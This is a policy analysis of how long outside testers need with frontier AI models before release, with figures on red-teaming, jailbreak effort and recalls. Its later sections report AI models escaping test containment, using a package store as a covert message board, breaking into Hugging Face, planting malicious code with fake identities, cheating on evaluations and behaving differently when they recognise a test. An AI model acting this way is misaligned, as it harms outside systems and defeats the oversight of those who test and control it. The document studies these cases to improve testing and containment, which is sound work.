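| Expert red-teaming | 10 | Days 3–12, alongside the rest | Estimate |
| Analysis | 3 | Days 16–18 | Estimate |
| Developer's reply | 3 | Days 19–21 | METR's wait for its most important answers |
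| Fixes | 5 | Days 22–26 | Estimate |
| Retest | 4 | Days 27–30 | Estimate |
| Human study | 60 | Alongside, but ends much later | Estimate |

Without the human study, these steps would take 40 working days if done one after another. Red-teaming can run alongside the capability tests, which cuts the total to 30 working days, or six weeks. The last four steps before the human study can't overlap much, because a developer can't fix a problem before the testers have described it.

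Getting access can take much longer than two days if testers want the weights on a classified network. Once they have access, testers often share a single connection and soon reach its usage limit, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Ten days of access under a tight limit may allow only two days' worth of runs. Testers also have to contain the model, since models broke out of test environments several times in 2026. The AI Security Institute reported in October that it had changed the security of its own tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that independent research centres check the US government's assessments. It acknowledges that this would add time, but considers the delay manageable because the centres already have secure facilities and government contracts.

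Adapting an existing test is quicker than inventing one. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, build tools for a particular model or repeat failed tests. New tests can also be expensive. The evaluation company EquiStamp told Axios that to build a harder hacking benchmark, it would have to buy details of unpublished software flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each.

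Five days also leaves little time for elicitation. The security company Armadin needed four weeks of extra training and human expertise before its AI agents beat every public hacking benchmark, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). Testers who stopped after one week would presumably have recorded lower scores for the same underlying models.

Human studies are the slowest step because researchers have to recruit participants, supervise them and grade the results. In one such study, UK AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one compared with those who had only the internet, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Such a result is closer to what a regulator wants to know than a quiz score is. If researchers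 also want to test the protocols in a laboratory, 60 working days may be too few.

The developer's reply can also take longer than three days. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work, it assessed a version dated 11 February 2026 and received a revised one on 3 March. METR (2026) published its review on 12 March, 29 days after the first version and five weeks after the model's release. The time needed for fixes varies even more. OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent within one business day, whereas Fable 5 returned with a new filter after 19 days, which included negotiations with the government.

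### How much time testers have had

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, lists the access times that developers and evaluators disclosed up to April 2026. An AI model did the research and miclchen only spot-checked it, so individual entries may be wrong. Developers don't disclose access times for many models, and those times may differ from the ones below.

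| Model | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | CAISI | One-week window |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | CAISI | One-week window, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
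| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |

None of these tests lasted the 20 business days given in the EU's Code of Practice. The GPT-5 test came closest. METR got its first checkpoint exactly four weeks before release, but it's unclear whether METR still had access at the end of those four weeks.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or scheme against their users, received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January and a second on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, 12 days after Apollo received the first checkpoint. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time.

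In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. The disclosed figures broadly fit this account. OpenAI started recruiting outside experts about seven months before it launched GPT-4 in 2023, and its red-teamers seem to have had about ten weeks with successive versions of GPT-4o before the model launched in 2024. In early 2025 METR had a week with GPT-4.5. But METR's evaluations differ from open-ended red-teaming, and METR had only six days with o1-preview as early as September 2024.

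Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* reported in August 2025 that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, credited greater access from OpenAI and better methods for a more meaningful evaluation of GPT-5. The improvement in access doesn't seem to have spread. In July 2026 some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blamed testers' dependence on the companies' goodwill.

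### Results depend on effort

Testers can get very different results from the same model depending on how many times they try each task. If a model completes a dangerous task in 5 per cent of attempts, a tester who tries once will probably see it fail. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.95^*k*, which is 40 per cent for ten attempts and over 99 per cent for a hundred. UK AISI normally repeats each task ten times for each model. That gives a reasonable estimate of the average but can easily miss something the model does once in fifty tries, which matters because an attacker can keep trying until one attempt succeeds.

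A model's score also depends on how much computing it may use on each attempt. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that raising the usual cap changes how capable a model appears, how difficult a task it can solve and how fast the field seems to be moving. With Irregular, a security company, it also found that testers need to give recent models large computing budgets to understand their hacking ability. But when METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget until then, it saw only modest gains after the first 5 million.

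The software around the model, called a scaffold, can matter as much. It lets the model use tools and work through a task in steps. According to UK AISI, the best outside scaffolds in late 2024 raised average success on a set of programming problems by almost 40 per cent over a basic one, though the gap has since narrowed. METR's standard measure is the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when the model succeeds at such tasks half the time. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with METR's own scaffold, but less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex scaffold. The two runs used slightly different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but testers who had only had time to set up the Codex scaffold would have seriously underestimated the model.

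After the runs finish, somebody has to decide what counts as a success. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI began releasing in June 2026, METR (2026) found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these cases:

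| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It based its judgment that the model wasn't far more capable than others partly on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. Running the same tasks for a few more days wouldn't have helped much, because METR needed tasks that the model couldn't cheat on, and building those takes longer than any of the windows in the table above.

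Safeguard tests show most clearly that results depend on time, because the result is often a number of hours. UK AISI found that one model took its experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of its red team said that defeating one model's protections against biological misuse took about five hours, while getting the same model to comply with other harmful requests took about ten minutes. In the spring of 2026, the team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Testers who stopped after an hour could truthfully report that they had found no way past the stronger protections.

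### The chance of missing a flaw

A simple calculation helps to compare windows. Suppose a particular flaw turns up on average once per 40 hours of expert work. If it is equally likely to turn up in any hour, the chance of missing it after *T* hours is:

P(miss) = exp(−T/40)

With an eight-hour working day, the results are as follows.

| | 3 working days | 10 working days | 21 working days |
|---|---|---|---|
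| One tester | 55% | 14% | 1.5% |
| Five testers | 5% | 0.005% | Practically zero |

This assumes that the model stays the same throughout and that testers spend every hour attacking, never duplicate each other's work and recognise the flaw when they see it. Real testing will fall short of all these assumptions. But 40 hours is cautious compared with UK AISI's published times of five or six hours.

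A window of 21 calendar days contains 15 working days. If access takes two and analysis three, ten remain for attacks. In that time, a single tester would miss the flaw 14 per cent of the time and five testers would almost never miss it. But the developer would get the findings on the last day. With time for the reply, fixes and retest in the schedule above, an evaluation needs 17 working days in addition to the attacks, which is more than the whole window.

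A 30-day window has about 21 working days, and the full cycle would leave four of them for attacks. In four days, one tester would miss the flaw 45 per cent of the time, and five testers would miss it 2 per cent of the time. The capability tests would also have to shrink. A 90-day window has about 64 working days and would leave 47 for attacks, in which case one tester would miss the flaw less than once in 10,000 tries. It would also be just about long enough for a human study.

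Adding four testers reduces the chance of missing this flaw within the 30-day window from 45 to 2 per cent, and costs far less than delaying a frontier model by another two months. But extra staff can't always make up for a shorter window. Five developers can't retrain a filter in a fifth of the time, and a study in which participants spend six weeks in a laboratory takes at least six weeks.

Testers are much more likely to miss something when a system has several flaws. UK AISI says its work with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 revealed dozens. If a system had ten independent flaws that each took 40 hours to find on average, one tester working for ten days would have a 77 per cent chance of missing at least one. UK AISI has also found weaknesses in every system it has tested, so a regulator learns very little from hearing that testers found a flaw. The regulator would learn more from how many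 hours they took and whether a fix increased that time.

Better safeguards also make a fixed window less effective. If the 40-hour flaw became 40 times harder to find, five testers would miss it 59 per cent of the time after 21 working days, and 31 per cent of the time even with the 47 attack days of the 90-day window. The flaw would also be harder for attackers to find, but a popular model has many users. If 10,000 of them each tried for ten minutes, they would spend more than 1,600 hours in total, though most would be much less skilled than the testers.

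The weakest part of the calculation is its assumption that testers find flaws at a steady rate. Fable 5's testers had spent thousands of hours on its safeguards before launch, yet Amazon still found a jailbreak. If that flaw had taken the original testers an average of 40 hours to find, their chance of missing it even after 1,000 hours would have been about one in 70 billion. Either it was much harder for them to find or they weren't looking in the right place. More hours from the same testers may therefore uncover less than the formula predicts, and a new team may uncover more. A regulator with money for 800 hours should probably divide them between two independent teams.

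### Fixed windows and the alternatives

Some people object that a fixed window suits few models. Three weeks is too long for an update that changes a chatbot's tone and too short for a model with an ability that nobody has a test for. A deadline also encourages testers to run the tests they already have, since a new method might not be ready in time.

The objection is right about the length, but a legal minimum protects testing time in a way that flexible arrangements don't. UK AISI got three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 under a flexible arrangement. A developer with a launch date will nearly always want the shorter test, and a voluntary tester has little bargaining power. A statute can set a minimum period and still let the regulator finish early.

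Several proposals would scale the test to the risk. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for models with large jumps in ability, and white-box access for step changes or cases where the release decision depends on the result. But they suggest at least 20 business days at every level, so they mainly scale the depth of access rather than the time. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, links the same 20 days to "substantially novel systems". Linking the time to novelty seems the better use of testers' time when a developer releases a new version every 12 weeks.

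METR checked whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fitted the trend of earlier models and concluded in about two weeks that it was a low-risk improvement. METR extended that conclusion to six months of further development, provided nothing broke the trend. A regulator could treat small updates similarly, clearing a line of models for six months and requiring only a five-day check of each update. A model that scored well above the trend would get the full test.

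Someone has to choose the level before the tests have shown how dangerous the model is, and developers would have a reason to describe every release as minor. A regulator could instead set the level using a short standard test, but a developer might then train the model to look unremarkable on it. Keeping the questions secret and changing them regularly would help. So would a rule that any open-weight release of a highly capable model gets the longest window, because nobody can disguise an open-weight release.

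Outside testers could also gain time, without delaying the launch, by starting earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", since a misaligned model could do damage during training or internal tests. Some evaluators therefore want outside testing during training.

The tested checkpoint may then differ too much from the released model. Charnock and colleagues warn that this can happen even over 20 business days, and the model METR tested changed within three days. METR partly dealt with this by running its two longest tasks on both an early checkpoint and a later version. Each task would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. The model failed all ten attempts, so there was no sign that the later training had made a difference on those tasks.

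A law could divide the work in the same way. Testers would have 20 working days for elicitation and capability tests on a checkpoint from late in training, then five with the final weights and filters to repeat the most important tests. If a score rose by more than an agreed amount, the regulator could have another ten days. Testers need separate time at the end for the safeguards, because results from an unfinished filter are weak evidence about the finished one. They would find more problems on this schedule than in 25 days spent entirely on an early version.

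### How much automation can save

Automation already saves testers a lot of reading. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an AI monitor checked 385 runs for cheating and flagged 27, so METR's staff could concentrate on those transcripts. Human reviewers confirmed cheating in 14. The monitor had caught 95 per cent of known cheating by other models, but a similar monitor caught only 79 per cent of artificial examples of a model deliberately underperforming. UK AISI has released one tool that helps people follow what an agent did and another that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough. It has also automated some of its attacks on safeguards.

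Evaluators still need judgement when they use these tools, as GPT-5.6 Sol showed. The tools also use computing power, which already makes large tests too expensive for some evaluators, and they are of little use over a connection with a tight usage limit.

If automation halved the time for adapting tests, elicitation, long runs and analysis, the 30-day schedule would fall only to about 26 days, because the testers would still be waiting for the red team. Halving the red-teaming time too would bring the total to 22 working days, or about a month. Twelve of those days would be for the developer's reply, the fixes and the retest, so a developer who answers quickly would then matter more than faster testers.

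## What can be found before release and what only shows later

A regulator that can spend four weeks testing each model still has to decide when to test. It could test while the developer is training the model, before the company's staff start using it, before outsiders can use it, or once it is on the market.

| Moment | What testers can learn | What the developer can still change |
|---|---|---|
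| During training | How fast skills are growing, and whether training rewards cheating | Almost everything, including whether to continue |
| Before internal deployment | What the model does on long tasks with tools | Further training, staff permissions, monitoring |
| Before release | The skills of a nearly final model and the strength of its safeguards | Filters, choice of customers, launch date |
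| After release | What real users do with it and which attacks work | Filters and access; for a closed model, withdrawal |

Testing during training leaves the developer the most options. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company searched the records of a training run that had contributed to the model mainly responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that attempts to find hidden files, inspect network settings and probe the limits of tools had become more common during the run, and that the training had reinforced them. A tester who noticed this in June could have asked OpenAI to change the training tasks or stop the run. But OpenAI found the trend using monitors it had improved with hindsight, so a tester at the time might have missed it. A model is also unfinished during training, so a low score on a dangerous skill offers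 little reassurance about the final version.

Just before internal deployment, testers can check whether a model stays within its instructions, and the developer can still limit what it can access. An Anthropic researcher asked an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to try to escape a sealed test environment and send a message. It succeeded, then went further and gained broad internet access, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026). Anthropic also reviewed the model for 24 hours before using it more widely inside the company as an agent. The model's most worrying behaviour appeared only during that wider use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Anthropic had found it hard to test long tasks on a network in so little time.

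### Dangerous skills and weak safeguards

Testers can measure a model's dangerous skills fairly well by the time it is nearly ready for release. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks, which takes 32 steps to capture. The institute reported that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and captured the whole network in three of ten attempts, while the next best model averaged 16 steps.

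The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models captured it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. The range also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

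Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI released the model only days later. It is less clear whether the institute tested GPT-6 Astra before release.

With so few days left, OpenAI could have responded to the result by tightening a filter or restricting access, but it could hardly have retrained the model. It gave GPT-6.2 Astra its highest cyber risk rating, "Critical", at launch, and UK AISI's findings support that rating. When the results came out about two weeks after the launch, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their defences. If a government tests models partly to give defenders a head start, it should issue such warnings before the launch, even if it withholds the details.

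Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, so no testing window would have been long enough to create it. The models then solved it the first time the institute tried them on it. A test that a model passes every time can't show how much more the model could do. The security company Irregular's tests could still measure some further improvement. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on hard challenges rose from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any in the top category.

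Skill tests also show how strong the safeguards need to be. When OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra based on early results, the company expanded its safeguard testing before release. Outside testers can then attack the filters while the developer still has time to fix them, as they did in 2025.

### Tested versions and released versions

A checkpoint can differ in skill from the released model. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview captured UK AISI's 32-step range in six of ten attempts, while an earlier one did so in three. With only ten attempts each, two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the later checkpoint also captured an industrial control network that no earlier model had captured, so it probably was more capable.

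The software and instructions around a model can matter even more than the checkpoint. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises computer infrastructure. The rate of compromise could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT customers get. A testing law should require access to both the bare model and the finished product. A regulator that tested only the product might have seen almost nothing wrong with a model that was dangerous inside the company, and one that tested only the bare model would have overestimated the danger to ordinary users.

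Testers also can't predict every use. Ziosi and colleagues say that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, partly because a frontier model's abilities depend on its prompts, its tools and the other systems that customers connect it to. Before release, testers can try a model with a web browser and a programming tool, but not with an accounting program that a customer will connect months later.

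A model's capabilities can change when the developer updates it. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to capture Zero Energy and cost $429 in model usage, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both would get the same pass-or-fail result, but an attacker could make more than twice as many attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra for the same money.

### When a model recognises a test

Some models can tell that they are being tested, which makes their good behaviour in tests less reassuring. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that it had put an open-source agent in a sealed environment and taken some steps to disguise the environment. The agent still identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was.

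Developers report the same problem in their 2026 system cards. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra describes more signs that the model recognised evaluations. Testers usually look for such signs in a model's written reasoning, but Anthropic notes that models don't always write down everything they are thinking, as tests in the Mythos 5 system card show. Counting the times a model mentions a test therefore probably underestimates how often it recognises one.

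In late July 2026 UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with live internet access. The model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. Anthropic and UK AISI both found newer models less aggressive but disagree about the reason, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Better training may have changed their behaviour, or they may have realised they were in a test.

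Anthropic's own experiments have the same ambiguity. The company recreated an earlier incident in which Mythos 5 attacked real systems. In the simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the results don't show how they would behave on a real network.

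A model can also claim to be in a simulation when it isn't. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for treating its real targets as simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Anthropic edited the record of the earlier incident to make the surroundings look more real, then ran the model again from that point. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of harm but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

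Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model writes that it is in a simulation. That seems right, but it doesn't make good behaviour equally informative, so a regulator should be more willing to act on a failed behaviour test than to approve a model because it passed one. Skill tests have less of this problem, since a model that captures a network has the skill whether or not it thinks the network is real. A model might still hide a skill by deliberately underperforming.

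### What surfaces after release

Release exposes a model to far more situations than any test does. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million. In 10,000 test conversations, testers would have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it. A product with ten million conversations a day would produce about ten cases daily, though the developer would still have to recognise them.

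Outsiders also find problems after release. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release, and CAISI found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent after its launch. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to trusted partners on 9 June, and about seven weeks later UK AISI caught it recklessly attacking real people. Anthropic accepts that it had no warning of misconduct this severe from its pre-release audits. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no solution within the permitted scope and gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real.

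GPT-6 Astra had a similar problem. Gooding recounts in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI praised the model in its launch announcement for respecting the boundaries of its tasks. On 28 September, after the release, UK AISI reported that in simulations the model carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because a model can stay within its boundaries on ordinary work but exceed them in a hacking exercise.

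Some problems are found late only because nobody looked for them earlier. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during an Anthropic test. Anthropic released the finished model on 5 February and did not discover the break-in until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 test records, had missed it. The company then searched roughly 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further incidents of similar severity. A testing law could require developers to search their test records for contact with real systems before release. Such a requirement would have given Anthropic a chance to find this incident six months sooner.

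### Harm before release

The 2026 incidents show that a model can damage outside systems before any customer has it. They involved models at quite different stages.

| Tester | Model | Release status | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Unreleased | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | In a routine pre-release test | Attacked a real company whose name matched the fictional target's |
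| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | In a routine pre-release test | Published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems |
| Anthropic | Internal research model | Unreleased | Broke into a company's application, then stopped on realising it was real |
| OpenAI | Internal research model | Never meant for release | Led the break-in at Hugging Face |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public since 9 July | Copied some private test data from Hugging Face |
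| UK AISI | Claude Mythos 5 | Released to selected partners | Tried to plant malicious code, using fake identities |
| UK AISI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Took two unauthorised actions in one run |

Meta has also reported that its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The break-in at Hugging Face was the most serious of these incidents. OpenAI had set its agents a hacking test and allowed them to install software only through an internal package store. Agents had already learned in May and June to use the store as a message board and to reach the internet through it. An internal team saw both in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't understand why the messages mattered. Staff rebuilt the store and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had regained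 internet access and had a new message board.

On 11 July the agents started running their own code on Hugging Face's servers, eventually on 41 of them, to find answers to the test. For 198 of the test's 898 tasks, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer, and these tasks made up 93 per cent of those discussed on the message board. Many agents had already obtained the required answer by cheating, but they believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. The grader did not check this, so breaking into Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

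A release-based testing rule would not have prevented this. The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so no testing window would have opened for it. A window for GPT-5.6 Sol would have closed by 9 July, two days before the agents ran code at Hugging Face. Even if testers had found that Sol was dangerously good at hacking, OpenAI could have kept testing it internally.

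### Testing needs containment of its own

Texas congressman Greg Casar responded to the Hugging Face incident by calling for mandatory safety testing and disclosure of security incidents. Disclosure would have helped, but a duty to test would not have been enough, because the agents broke out during a test.

Tests like these are dangerous partly because finding the limit of a model's ability means switching off filters, setting very hard tasks and letting the model work for many hours. In each of these cases the containment also failed or was missing. OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the package store. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic and its evaluation partner Irregular each misunderstood the set-up, which left an internet connection open. UK AISI had deliberately switched on internet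 access so that the models could download tools.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, and Mythos 5 took 17 of those. The institute found no resulting real-world harm. Nobody was monitoring the evaluation live, so the institute learned of the behaviour from a general security alert about data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network. It stopped every run within about an hour of discovering the problem, but the behaviour had started three days earlier.

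Any law that requires more testing should therefore set standards for the testers, including government ones. UK AISI (2026) now accepts that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model misbehaves. It has decided to require a justification for each grant of internet access, and it is adding live monitoring. Testers should also check that a task has a solution, state which systems are off limits, and let the model give up. Some UK AISI runs wrongly led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules, though agents misbehaved in other runs too.

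Monitors that rely on a model's reasoning aren't enough. Anthropic tested a new one on the Mythos 5 incident and found that it would have missed the attack, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the network as simulated. Network traffic is harder to explain away. Anthropic's new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

Tighter containment makes tests less realistic. A model without internet access can't fetch the tools a real attacker would use, so its score may be too low. It can also more easily recognise an obviously sealed environment as a test. Copying selected websites into the sealed network would solve part of the problem. Even with the remaining limitations, a somewhat less realistic test is better than an attack on a stranger's computers.

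### Moving the trigger to internal deployment

These incidents give lawmakers a reason to start the testing window when a developer's staff begin using a model for real work. By then it may already have wide permissions and few safeguards. Starting the window then would cover models the developer never sells and give it more time to respond to findings, since staff may use a model for months before its release, as they did with GPT-4.

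Developers can object that such a rule extends to research. A laboratory makes many models that nobody outside will use, and OpenAI started training runs for several in May and June 2026. If the government tested three models one after another for four weeks each, testing would take 12 weeks. It is also hard to separate trying a model from using it, since an engineer who asks a new checkpoint to fix a bug in the training software is doing both. Safety researchers sometimes deliberately train models to misbehave, and making them wait for permission could slow the work the rule was meant to encourage.

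The objection is convincing against a waiting period for every research model, but much weaker against a testing window triggered by what a model can access. Researchers could experiment freely on isolated machines, and the window would start only before a highly capable model got access to the company's working code, its training systems or the internet. Companies already decide who and what gets such access, so they could tell fairly easily when the window must start.

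Even this trigger would have missed the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents were still in training and evaluation and had not begun real work. To prevent similar incidents, lawmakers would need to impose a separate duty on developers to contain and monitor capable models from the first time those models can use tools. Developers could meet this duty without waiting for a regulator or handing over unpublished research. Since outsiders can't see whether developers comply, developers should also have to report any escape from containment, even a harmless one. An OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet without permission in late May, so a prompt report could have warned a regulator roughly six weeks before the break-in.

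## Harm prevented against time lost

Whether to test a model before release or act afterwards depends on how much harm a regulator could still prevent once the model is out, and on what people lose by waiting for it.

### What a recall can undo

A developer can switch off a hosted model because it runs on servers the developer controls. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline less than five hours after the Commerce Department's letter arrived, which ended both harmful and beneficial public use. But a recall can't undo harm that has already happened. If a user got a workable protocol for growing a virus before the shutdown, on the model's second day, the user still has it, and a hospital can't get stolen patient records back.

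How much harm a recall prevents depends on how quickly the harm builds up and how quickly the regulator acts. In the earlier hypothetical case, a developer released a hosted model on 1 March and a hospital reported a break-in on 15 March. Suppose the harm builds up evenly over 12 weeks, until customers move to a successor without the flaw.

| Legal route | Restriction takes effect | Share of the harm it prevents |
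|---|---|---|
| Provisional order under the FRONTIER Act | Day 25 | 70% |
| EU interim measures | Day 31 | 63% |
| EU evaluation for systemic risk | Day 80 | 5% |
| Full EU procedure | Day 107 | None |

The real shares could be lower, because attackers with a new hacking tool probably do most of their damage in the first weeks, before software companies have patched the flaws it finds. The example also assumes that somebody notices the problem within two weeks. If nobody notices someone using a model to plan a biological attack, a recall won't prevent the attack, however quickly the law allows one.

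For an open-weight model, the share is close to zero on every route. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risk from such models, but only at the right chokepoints. A regulator could order the developer to take down its copy and ask download sites to remove theirs. That would stop casual users, but a determined group needs only one copy. Testing before release is therefore most valuable for open-weight models, where post-market powers are least useful.

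A developer could make an open release partly reversible by offering the model as a hosted service first and publishing the weights perhaps 60 days later. During those 60 days, the public could use the model, and the regulator could see how people misuse it while the developer could still switch it off. Researchers who need the weights and companies that want to run the model on their own machines would have to wait, but that still seems better than keeping the model from everyone for 60 days.

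### Weights published abroad

No national rule can delay an upload by a company with no business in the country. A legislature can bar domestic cloud companies from offering the model and government agencies from using it. This would limit ordinary commercial use and so prevent some accidents, but attackers would still download the model.

Testing domestic models can still give people time to prepare for foreign ones. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that American frontier models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If testers find in January that a new American model can break into a hospital's network unaided, an open Chinese model might be able to do the same between July and the following January. If the testers warned hospitals, they would have at least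 a few months to fix their systems, even if no one had the power to block the American model's release.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. An American official could use the hotline to warn China that a new ability is dangerous before a Chinese company publishes a model that has it, though this would reveal a sensitive finding to a rival.

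Foreign releases also limit what a government gains by holding back a domestic open-weight model. If a comparable foreign model will appear in nine months, blocking the domestic one prevents at most nine months of harm. Nine months may still be enough time to patch a lot of software.

### When a window delays a launch

A testing window delays a launch only if it lasts longer than the developer's own preparations. In the earlier release calendar, those preparations took 17 days, so a 21-day window on the final weights delayed the launch by four days.

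The same calculation explains why companies argued over the length of the American window. According to the lobbying firm BGR, some industry officials wanted to cut the draft executive order's 90-day window to 14 days. In the calendar, a 14-day window would fit within the developer's 17 days and would not delay the launch. But 14 days include only ten working days, half of the 20 given in the EU's Code of Practice.

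While testers work alongside the developer, the developer's main expense is the time of the engineers who help them. Delaying a finished product costs much more, because the company earns nothing from the model while rivals may launch first and a successor is already on the way. If a developer releases a new version every 12 weeks, a 21-day delay cuts the model's time as the newest version by a quarter, unless the developer postpones the successor too.

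### The cost of the June 2026 delays

The withdrawal of Fable 5 kept a finished model from the public for 19 days, and the limited preview of GPT-5.6 did so for 13. These two cases are the best evidence so far of what is lost when a model is delayed, but neither provides a clear figure.

*Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third. That is about $127 million a day in the second quarter and $185 million a day in the third. The withdrawal fell almost entirely in the second quarter, when revenue grew by about 144 per cent, so any loss is hard to see in the accounts. Sales might have grown even faster without the withdrawal.

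FutureSearch, a forecaster, tried to isolate the shutdown's effect by updating a financial model of Anthropic while the shutdown was under way. *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) kept the central revenue forecast at an annual rate of about $93 billion by May 2027. It lowered the chance of a stock market listing before 21 May 2027 from about 88 to 78 per cent, and the low-end valuation from $750 billion to $627 billion. After the government lifted the controls, the low-end valuation recovered to about $720 billion.

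These are one forecaster's judgements, but later events are consistent with them. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest initial public offering on record. FutureSearch's explanation is that Anthropic's fast-growing programming product ran on older models, which the order didn't affect.

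The more lasting harm is probably uncertainty. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the government could take similar action again and that this could cause "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Investors can plan for a three-week test before every launch, but not for a phone call giving the company 90 minutes to shut down a product.

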